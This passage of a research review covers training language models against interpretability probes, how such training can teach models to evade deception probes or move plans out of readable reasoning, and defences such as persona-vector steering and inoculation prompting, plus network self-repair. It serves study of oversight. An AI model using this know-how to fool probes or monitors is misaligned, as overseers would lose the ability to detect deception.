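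McGrath says that deleting the directions for pirate speech from the gradient fails to block it, because the model finds another way to express the concept. For example, suppose that the amount of pirate style in the output is p + 0.2u, where p is the labelled feature and u is a component that no one has identified, and that matching the training text requires a total of 1. If the developer blocks all changes to p, each step closes the gap only 1/26 as fast, but gradient descent keeps raising u until it reaches 5 and the style is complete.

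Critics on LessWrong turned this into a general objection. They argued that selecting among the parts of a gradient makes a difference only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all of them, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the parts they can't.

The objection is strongest when fitting the data still requires what the developer has blocked. McGrath's main principle is not to fight gradient descent, and he cites preventative steering as one of his inspirations. In the toy example, a steering vector that supplied the whole pirate style during training would leave no gap for u to close, even if no one had identified u. But the developer must know what to supply, and McGrath acknowledges that Goodfire's techniques so far shape only relatively simple behaviours. He adds that researchers still don't know how to keep their labels accurate as the model's features change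 during training.

McGrath also accepts that naive training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, and that using interpretability in both training and testing creates "a real tension". He proposes using tools that need little compute for training, since every calculation adds to the cost of training, and slow, thorough tools for testing. For testing, he suggests AI agents that investigate a model at length and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. But he notes that the most successful tools so far share assumptions about how networks represent things, so they could fail together. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

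Goodfire has a commercial interest in these arguments. It sells a platform called Silico for developing models, and OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, 2026). Goodfire also works on detection, and in September it published probes for reward hacking (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors of OpenAI's models and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) called the four credible partners. This is consistent with his rule against training on interpretability, since an assessor tests a model without training it. Still, a company that does both kinds of work has to keep its testing tools separate from its training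 tools, and outsiders will want to check that it does.

### Arike's conditions

In July 2026 Goodfire announced that it had used Silico to reproduce its method of using probes as rewards, and people on Twitter accused it of implementing the Most Forbidden Technique. Rauno Arike, an AI safety researcher, replied with a review of the experiments, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026). He accepts Kokotajlo's version of the rule as the real red line, but not a ban on every use of internals. His main evidence is *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which trained models against deception probes on coding tasks. The review supports training on internals when:

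- developers keep other measures for testing, and these neither share the probe's blind spots nor degrade along with it
- the pressure is indirect, so that no gradient passes through the probe
- the model can find an honest way to earn a high reward
- the penalty for detected deception is large enough, and a second penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour
- developers guard against changes in how the model represents deception, for instance by running the probe on a frozen copy or training new probes afterwards

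The need for an honest option resembles Nanda's point about the easiest path, and Arike uses it to reconcile experiments that seem to conflict. A model can avoid false claims fairly easily by stating what it knows and otherwise admitting ignorance. In an experiment where models did learn to evade probes, the researchers rewarded the behaviour that the probes detected, so honesty could not earn a high reward. But developers can't always check beforehand that an honest option exists. For example, they may not know whether a model can find an honest solution to a very hard programming task. Arike leaves open whether penalties in such cases would push a model towards hiding deception in its activations.

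The value of indirect pressure is also in dispute. *No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) rejects the optimism that followed *The Obfuscation Atlas*. One participant in the discussion argued that a model's internal representations are as much a part of its policy (the way it chooses its outputs) as anything else. A reply gave the counterexample of rotating everything that a network's layers write into the residual stream and undoing the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. This leaves the outputs unchanged but changes what a fixed probe reads. The reply added that a probe's score in the reward favours some outputs over others, but doesn't favour one internal version of the same output over another. The reply is right about the immediate incentive, but learning new outputs could still change the activations as a side effect.

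Arike thinks developers should prefer training on probes to training on monitors that read the chain of thought. Developers can hold out probes that use other layers or other training data, and can train new ones afterwards. If a penalty on written reasoning moves a plan out of the text and into the activations, every monitor that reads the text will miss it. People can also read written reasoning for themselves, so auditors lose more if training damages it. Training on probes can change the text too, but Arike says that the evasions researchers have observed so far, such as presenting a hard-coded answer as good engineering, are fairly easy to spot in the written reasoning. His argument therefore depends partly on readable reasoning, and will be weaker if models come to write down less of what they compute.

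### Disagreements among the defenders

Byrnes rejects the straightforward use of probes on language models, while Arike accepts it under his conditions. Nanda worries about retraining probes during training. Arike suggests that retraining them might be useful, though he notes that it made little difference in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Nanda also guesses that using internals only to improve capabilities, such as writing tidier code, would damage auditing less than using them to make a model safe. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, however, rules out any capabilities training once training on interpretability has begun.

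Under that rule, training on interpretability comes at the very end. A commenter on williawa's post also favoured the end, but because a test eventually loses its value as a held-out measure, and developers might as well train on it then. Williawa preferred to start early, while the model is less able to work against the probe, in the hope that good motives learned then will persist.

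## The case for putting compensation to use

Some researchers rely on gradient descent's response to an intervention, which the people who argue about monitors mostly treat as a hazard. If training compensates for a fixed disturbance, as it did when it cancelled the constant 3 in the toy network, a developer can choose the disturbance so that the compensation is useful. For instance, to keep a model from becoming malicious, the developer can intervene to make it more malicious during training, then remove the intervention when training ends.

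By the same reasoning, suppressing the malice during training instead would probably make the model more malicious once the suppression stopped, because the weights would have learned to supply whatever the suppression took away.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed for this purpose. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or hallucination (making up false information). Finding one requires only the name of the trait and a description of it in plain language. Grant and colleagues followed the same procedure, and for "evil" it went like this:

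1. The model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait. It answers each one under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that tells it to be evil, and again under an ordinary system prompt.
2. A second language model scores every answer for evil from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a pair of answers if the evil one scores at least 50 and the ordinary one scores below 50.
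3. At each layer, they average the activations over all the kept evil answers and subtract the average over the ordinary ones. The difference is the persona vector, v.

In preventative steering, the researcher adds a vector εv to the activations at every token during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. A model trained on evil answers would normally have to become more evil to fit them, but the vector supplies that change, "relieving it of the pressure to do so".

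Chen and colleagues tested the method on two models of seven and eight billion parameters. They used training data that cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a narrow fault in the data makes a model behave badly in general. One dataset contained wrong answers to maths problems, and models fine-tuned on it became evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. Preventative steering limited these changes, with little or no loss on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also reduced the traits, but made the model less capable.

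The method depends on finding a suitable vector. When Grant and colleagues told another model, Qwen3-4B, to be evil, it refused nearly every time, so their procedure found a direction that separated refusals from ordinary answers. Training with that direction gave no protection. They then computed a vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers that a different model had written. Adding this vector made Qwen3-4B evil, and training with it cut the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2. But a vector can protect against a trait without producing it. Adding a vector for pirate speech didn't make Qwen3-4B talk like a pirate, yet training with it cut the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5.

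### Learning facts without learning to invent them

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic, applied the method to a more ordinary problem. A true fact that was absent from a language model's training data resembles a fabrication to the model, which would not have produced either. Fine-tuning on new facts can therefore teach the model those facts, or teach it to fabricate.

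The researchers collected 1,000 facts about events that happened after the model's training data ended and wrote 20 question-and-answer conversations about each. Fine-tuning on these conversations raised the model's accuracy on reworded questions from about 6% to 93%, but it also increased hallucination. The researchers compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the hallucination vector at inference, when the finished model runs, reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37%. Adding the vector during training left accuracy at 79%.

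Preventative steering kept 84% of the gain in accuracy, while steering at inference kept 36%. Removing the vector may have caused the remaining loss under preventative steering, since the model learned the facts with the vector present. But that loss is much smaller than the loss from subtracting a vector from a model that never trained with it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses a prompt for the same purpose. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025). Improving the oversight that let bad examples into training can be difficult or expensive, and Anthropic presents inoculation prompting as an alternative.

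Researchers hope the model will still learn everything the prompt doesn't mention. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues used training answers that were both playful and brief. A model trained with a prompt to be brief became almost as playful as one trained without it, but hardly any briefer. Tan and colleagues used answers written both in Spanish and in capital letters. When trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

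Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, express the idea mathematically. Suppose training is moving the probability of some answer towards q, and the original model gives it probability p. Up to a constant, the push on the weights is

β log(q/p)

where β sets the scale. A prompt that asks for the trait raises p, so less remains to be learned. If q is 40% and p is 5%, training must make the answer eight times as likely. If the prompt raises p to 30%, the remaining factor is only 1.33. If the prompt raises p to 80%, the logarithm is negative, and training makes the answer less likely.

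Wichers and colleagues found a case like this in a toy experiment and called it overinoculation. The original theory of inoculation prompting was that the prompt made bad behaviour a form of obedience, so training would not teach the model to disobey. But a member of the project, commenting on the LessWrong post *Inoculation prompting*, now thinks the method works by "prompting the model to behave worse than the training data", in which case training would not strengthen the bad persona.

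Under either version of the formula's explanation, a good prompt must elicit the trait strongly, and Wichers and colleagues found that such prompts protect better. But many prompts don't elicit the trait strongly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts for harmful behaviour often had little effect on the original model, possibly because it refused to comply. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

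### Relief and pushback

Anthropic's explanation of preventative steering is that the vector relieves the weights of the need to change. The toy network suggests that the weights could also push back. Suppose that fitting the training data requires an amount a of some trait, of which the weights supply c and the vector supplies ε. The loss is

(c + ε − a)²

and gradient descent brings c to a − ε. Let a be 3. Without a vector, c rises from 0 to 3, and the model acquires the trait. If ε is 3, the loss is zero from the start, and c stays at 0. If ε is 5, the model has more of the trait than the data require, so c falls to −2. After the researcher removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had before training.

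In several experiments, preventative steering pushed a trait below its original level, which relief alone can't do. In the follow-up to Chen and colleagues' work, the researchers fine-tuned models on correct medical answers and on answers the model itself had written, neither of which teaches the model bad traits. The vector had nothing to relieve, yet sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. Evil was already near zero and could not fall. Grant and colleagues started with a model that scored 77.7 for optimism and fine-tuned it on optimistic answers. Its score rose to 88.7 without a defence, fell to 67.5 with preventative steering, and barely changed with inoculation prompting, ending at 78.5.

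Grant and colleagues also applied both methods to a model that had already learned to be evil and scored 91.7. Its weights already fitted the evil data, so relief would have changed little. When they continued training on the same data with preventative steering, the model's score ended 61.0 points lower than when they continued without it. Stronger vectors lowered the score further, and at each strength the reduction was within 2.8 points of what the same vector prevented in a model that had never been evil. The toy network behaves the same way, since c ends at a − ε wherever it starts. Inoculation prompts drawn from a bank of up to ten lowered this model's score by at most 1.6 points. On a less evil model, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points more than further training without a defence, and preventative steering lowered it by 28.2 points more.

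### Measuring the gradient

Grant and colleagues, who include McGrath of Goodfire, looked for the cause in the gradient. At each token, they took the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations and computed its cosine with the evil persona vector:

C = cos(−∇L at hₜ, v)

A cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A positive C therefore means training would push the activations towards evil, and a negative C means it would push them away. The table compares the two defences on the most evil training data, a set of 4,681 answers. The first two rows describe the model before fine-tuning, and the last two after fine-tuning, with the vector or prompts removed.

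| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient cosine | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss per token | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |
| Change in activations along the evil direction | +5.7 | −7.0 | +2.2 |
| Evil score (0 to 100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

Inoculation prompting and steering with the persona vector protected the model about equally well, but their internal effects were quite different. Inoculation prompts raised the typical probability of each training token by about 41% and left almost no push along the evil direction, as expected from relief. The persona vector made the tokens about 23% less probable and reversed the push, and the model's own activations along that direction ended up below where they started. On milder data, an undefended model scored 34.3, compared with 1.3 with steering and 2.0 with prompting.

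Pushing back against an arbitrary vector doesn't protect a model. A random vector of the same length as the persona vector raised the loss almost as much, and the gradient pushed against it too, but a model trained with it kept 98% of the undefended evil score. A model trained with a sycophancy vector of that length kept 95%. Training with prompts that stated random facts, such as the speed of light, left 97% of the score, and prompts that requested neutrality left 95%. Prompts that asked for sycophancy left 66% on average, but final evil scores for individual prompts ranged from 12.1 to 84.0.

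The push against the vector also fades during training, as expected if the weights are compensating for the vector. With the vector present, the cosine went from −0.0226 to −0.0040, while the activations shifted away from evil and then stayed nearly constant. On the same weights without the vector, the cosine rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. This suggests further fine-tuning on similar data without the vector would initially push the protected model towards evil more strongly than it pushed the original model.

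### Why the loss is lowest where the gradient changes sign

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the vector's strength is the gradient along the vector, summed over the tokens. While a stronger vector still lowers the loss, gradient descent would also move the activations towards the trait, because both changes improve the fit to the data. The summed gradient is zero at the strength that minimizes the loss. Beyond that strength, the vector adds more of the trait than fits the data, so the loss rises and gradient descent would move the activations away from the trait. In the toy network, with c at 0 and a at 3, the loss is (ε − 3)², which is lowest at ε = 3, where the gradient with respect to c changes sign.

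For the evil vector, Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The average cosine only approximates the summed gradient, because it weights every token equally, but in 44 such comparisons it changed sign within 0.41 of the loss minimum. When they also included the inoculation prompts, the minimum moved to ε = 0.25, apparently because the prompts supplied part of what the vector would otherwise supply.

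Most of the persona vector's protection came at strengths where training was pushing back against it. At ε = 1, already slightly past the loss minimum, the evil score after training was still 63.3. It fell to 33.3 at ε = 2, where the loss was higher than with no vector, and to 2.8 at ε = 9. If the vector protected mainly by relief rather than pushback, it should have worked best near the minimum, where it explains the data best.

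This has a limit. At ε = 100 and above, the vector was so strong that the model produced only gibberish, which is the only reason its evil score was close to zero.

### Protection without a gradient along the vector

To test whether the push along the evil direction causes the change in behaviour, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly, without adding a vector or prompt to the forward pass. At every layer and token, they made the gradient's component along the persona vector point away from evil. After one pass through the evil data, the model scored 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. When they made the component point towards evil instead, a model training on harmless data reached 97.7, although its answers became much less coherent. Doing the same along a random direction had no such effect, so the direction of the push matters.

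Deleting the component, however, hardly protected an undefended model, which still scored 89.6. It could evidently learn to be evil through changes in other directions. With preventative steering, deleting the component raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Steering therefore still lowered the score by 46 points, about 70% of its effect with the gradient intact. With inoculation prompting, the deletion barely changed the score, from 1.2 to 1.1.

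So most of the protection doesn't need a gradient along the persona vector. The protection could still involve pushback against the vector, because training can counter the vector's downstream effects along other directions. Grant and colleagues calculate that at most about 8% of the change the vector makes to the gradient, by squared size, lies along the persona direction, so deleting that part leaves much of the response in place.

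The size of the reversal is also a poor guide to how well a defence works. On Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering shifted the gradient about seven times as far as inoculation prompting did, but left an evil score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for inoculation prompting. When Grant and colleagues used preventative steering against Spanish, it blocked the language completely at a strength where the average cosine was still slightly positive. Conversely, for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B, a very strong vector clearly reversed the gradient but lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0, whereas inoculation prompting lowered it to 60.7.

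The failure on hallucination seems to conflict with the experiment on new facts, where steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but the setups differed. That experiment added vectors at every layer and trained the model on true facts, while Grant and colleagues added one vector at a single layer and trained the model to hallucinate.

The cosine takes little compute and can still be a useful check before training. It correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while an equally strong sycophancy vector reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

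### Ablating the direction during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also compared preventative steering with concept ablation fine-tuning, the method Nanda mentioned, which sets the activations along chosen directions to zero throughout training. They proposed that ablation prevented evil and sycophancy because the original model's activations were negative along those directions, so setting them to zero moved them towards the trait, as preventative steering does.

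Grant and colleagues' measurements show how large this effect could be. Before fine-tuning, their model's activations had an average component of −22.9 along the evil direction. Setting that component to zero would move the activations an average of 22.9 units towards evil, four times as far as training on evil data without a defence moved them.

Helena Casademunt, one of the researchers behind the ablation method, tested this explanation on two models. Ablation changes the activations and also stops gradients from flowing through the chosen directions. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it had no benefit, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the effect. She later replaced ablation with a constant vector based on the average change that ablation makes. She had to add the vector in one model and subtract it in the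 other to reduce misalignment. Ablation may therefore steer one model towards misalignment, so that the weights don't have to learn it, and steer the other away from it.

Blocking gradients was not enough in the model where ablation seems to steer towards misalignment. Casademunt suggests that this model could still use other misaligned directions or learn to respond more strongly to the blocked ones. Either would be a way of routing around the intervention, which may also explain why deleting the gradient along the evil direction had so little effect on Grant and colleagues' undefended model.

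She thinks supplying a trait may be better than blocking it when the trait is very helpful for fitting the data, as malice is for data full of sabotage. Ablation may be better, in her view, when the model should not use some information at all, such as a misleading correlation in its training data, but developers would then have to find every direction that carries the information.

### The cost to harmless learning

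A defence that stops a model from learning anything would also stop it from learning to be evil. To check for this, Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters. An ideal defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. They drew a new random prompt for each training example, using prompt banks of different sizes.

| Defence | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
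|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Bank of 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Bank of 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Single prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

Every setting that nearly eliminated evil also nearly eliminated capitals. At least with this training procedure, developers who want to keep most of the harmless lesson, capitals, have to accept much of the harmful one, evil. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that these interventions also reduce a model's ability to learn narrow misalignment, which is the specific fault in its training data rather than bad behaviour in general.

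The results for prompts depend heavily on the training procedure. Grant and colleagues tried to reproduce the finding that a prompt about Spanish lets a model learn capitals. With their own procedure, the prompt suppressed both Spanish and capitals. When they changed the training data to translated answers and computed the loss only on the answers instead of on both prompts and answers, the model kept 92% of the capitals. With Tan and colleagues' full procedure, it kept 98%. The reverse experiment, where a prompt about capitals should have let the model learn Spanish, failed even with Tan and colleagues' procedure.

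Relief can't explain all of this. A single prompt asking for capital letters reduced the evil score to 18% of its undefended value, although it didn't ask for anything evil. The model may have linked everything in the training data to the prompt, and so expressed little of it once the prompt was removed.

### Dependence on context

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this kind of link accounts for part of the success of inoculation prompting. If every training example contains the same prompt, the model can learn to show a behaviour only when it sees that prompt. The behaviour then seems absent when the model is tested without it. In some of their experiments, even irrelevant prompts suppressed traits. For example, a prompt that gave the model a chess player's persona partly suppressed general misalignment when the model trained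 on bad medical advice. In other experiments, irrelevant prompts did not suppress traits, and when the data taught the model to write in Spanish and in capitals, the prompts made those traits generalise better.

Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so the model had no exact phrase to rely on. This usually restored the desired traits but also brought back much of the unwanted trait. They could not work out how much of the original protection came from context, and concluded that the share varies a lot between experiments.

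Preventative steering also depends on context, even though it uses no special prompt. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same short system prompt. When they tested with a different prompt, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the model trained with preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the one trained with inoculation prompting. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the evil behaviour that remained with either defence was therefore tied to the system prompt used in training.

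Conversely, a change of prompt can bring out a trait that ordinary tests miss. Tan and colleagues' protected models behaved well by default but became misaligned again when told "You are evil". In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, they did so in 90% of answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word for a quarantined environment in its training prompts. On tests resembling the training data, prompts mentioning quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts mentioning a simulation raised it to 0.43.

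To an auditor, this resembles obfuscation. A test without the right prompt can miss what these models have learned, even though no one trained them against a test.

Context does not fully explain the effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared trait-eliciting prompts with placebo prompts on three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Strong inoculation reduced misaligned behaviour from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and eliciting prompts protected better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the prompt. If the model had only learned to misbehave whenever it saw the prompt, it should have misbehaved in that test.

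### What would settle the mechanism

There is good evidence that models partly absorb a persona vector. Their activations move in the opposite direction, the push fades as they move, and removing the vector can leave less of a trait than the model had originally. It is less clear how much of the protection comes from this absorption, since most of the protection remained when the weights received no gradient along the vector.

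One could test this by taking a model protected by preventative steering and adding back the 7.0 units that its activations lost. If the evil score rose nearly to that of an undefended model, the shift would explain most of the protection. If it hardly rose, the protection would have to come from other changes to the weights. Adding back the full training vector would instead test whether the model has learned to give evil answers whenever the vector is present, much as inoculated models do when given their inoculation prompts.

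Researchers could also delete a larger part of the gradient's response. About 65% of the change that the vector makes to the gradient, by squared size, lies along a single direction, which only partly overlaps with the persona vector. If deleting the gradient's component along that direction ended the protection, this would be strong evidence for pushback in the wider sense. Grant and colleagues also leave open which tokens account for the changes in loss, and an average over whole answers could hide relief on the few words that express the trait.

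Researchers could judge the role of context more easily by varying the system prompts in training and then testing every model under many other prompts, including ones that ask for the trait. For hallucination, they could compare steering at one layer with steering at all layers, using the same data, to see whether the method failed because the vector was added at only one layer.

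## Does recovery after damage show learned compensation?

A model trained with a persona vector ends up with different weights than one trained without it, and the difference shows in its behavior once the vector is removed. In self-repair, later parts of a trained model make up for an ablated part while the weights stay fixed. The original weights already determine how the later parts respond, so the model can't have learned anything from the damage. Self-repair can still look like the effect of training with a persona vector, and people often cite it as proof that neural networks compensate for interventions. It remains to be explained why ordinary training gives a network this ability, and whether a network would use it if training continued with the damage in place.

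### Backup heads and copy suppression

The first known example comes from GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Anna". They measured performance by the difference between the two names' *logits*, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

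Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, find the right name in the sentence and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, and to their surprise the difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the right name's logit, and the researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly followed the wrong name.

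Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, confirmed that backup heads are responsible for the repair. Removing the name movers reduced a difference of 2.57 by 0.28. When the researchers also fixed the outputs of the backup heads they had identified to their values in the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond, the difference fell sharply. The response was also specific to the name movers. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups' responses did not stand out.

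Part of the repair in GPT-2 Small has a different cause. Two heads in the later layers lower the right name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them does in ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output.

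In the name task, the right answer is a copied word, so the suppressing heads lower its logit. Suppose the name movers add 3 to that logit and the suppressing heads subtract 1. If a researcher removes the name movers, the suppressing heads stop subtracting, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3 even though no other head has replaced the name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads, and that the backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

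### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger, seven-billion-parameter model with the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts whose correct completion is a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held constant. Its *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

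For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute much more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also contributed to the repair by lowering it less after an ablation. In the model's middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss.

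Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random units during training. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple networks in which ablating a component leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later component always cancels the ablated one, so their combined contribution is zero before and after the ablation. In the other, a later component outputs zero until the ablation, then supplies exactly what is missing, so only this network has a backup for the ablated component.

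### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

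Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial, so ablating them still did some harm on average. The repair also varied by token, from hardly any to more than the loss, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the direct effect was only weakly related to how much harm ablation did.

Some heads showed repair even though they had no attention or MLP layers after them. All that remained was LayerNorm, an operation that divides the residual stream by a number S, proportional to its length, before the model computes the logits. A head that predicts the right token usually writes in a direction that the stream already points in, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. S then drops to a smaller value, S′, and the division enlarges everything that is left. For a head with nothing but LayerNorm after it,

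Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the removed effect, and a ratio of about 1.034 would offset all of it.

However, LayerNorm rescales the logits of all tokens. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 13, and the head had no direct effect on it. The rival rises to 13.26 while the right token falls from 15 to 14.79. The right token's lead therefore shrinks by 0.47, from 2 to 1.53, so by this measure almost none of the damage has been repaired.

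Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for perhaps 30% of a head's direct effect. For each token, they divided the repair from LayerNorm by the head's direct effect and clipped the ratio to between 0% and 100%, then averaged the results. An average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm repairs the whole effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. They regard the figure as a rough sign that the mechanism matters.

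The researchers at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. After finding that LayerNorm played a role, they warned that other cases of self-repair might also be side effects of pushing a model's activations outside their normal range.

### Separating the sources of repair

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. These neurons, called erasure neurons, normally lower the correct token's logit, and they lower it less when a researcher ablates the head that raised it. A few neurons often account for much of the repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

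Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into its sources more exactly. They used the same kind of name task and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. Their equation is

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution they removed and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the repair from weaker copy suppression, B is the net repair from all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. The table gives their results for four Pythia models, in logits. A negative H means that the ablation improved the answer. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

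| Model | Removed (D) | Weaker suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Remaining loss (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

On this task, at least, self-repair in a small model is a poor guide to self-repair in a large one. The smallest model recovered mainly because suppression weakened. In Pythia-1B, a single backup head supplied most of the repair. In Pythia-12B, about two-thirds of the damage reached the output. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of its backup heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew by 0.30, so those heads were still helping. But the net repair was small, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction.

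Normalisation matters little here. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) likewise attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to it in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Both groups measured the difference between two answers' logits, while Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit. That may explain much of the disagreement, since rescaling changes the difference much less than a large logit.

### Why trained networks can repair damage

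Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this recovery by *iterative inference*, the idea that the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the answer and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. On this account, several heads may be able to perform the same function. The earliest one performs it and writes a signal to the residual stream that it has been done, so later ones contribute little. If a researcher ablates the earliest head, that signal is missing and one of the later heads performs the function instead.

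Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits this explanation well. When they added the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium to that head's own input, the head's direct effect shrank in proportion to the amount they added. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small also move names in other kinds of text, so they don't serve only as backups. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, they began to move names in the original task too. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do very basic jobs, such as keeping track of the previous token. Jobs that need several heads in sequence would also take a lot of capacity to repeat in later layers.

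Heads could also look redundant because a narrow test doesn't show everything they do. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce two parts that are redundant on all text, but parts with different roles can overlap on one task. This would explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 Small behaved so differently from one another before the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair doesn't involve anything switching on. They asked four models of seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they varied it gradually. If a later component were a standby, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise when the signal became too weak. Instead, the contributions followed nearly straight lines:

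E = own + γλ

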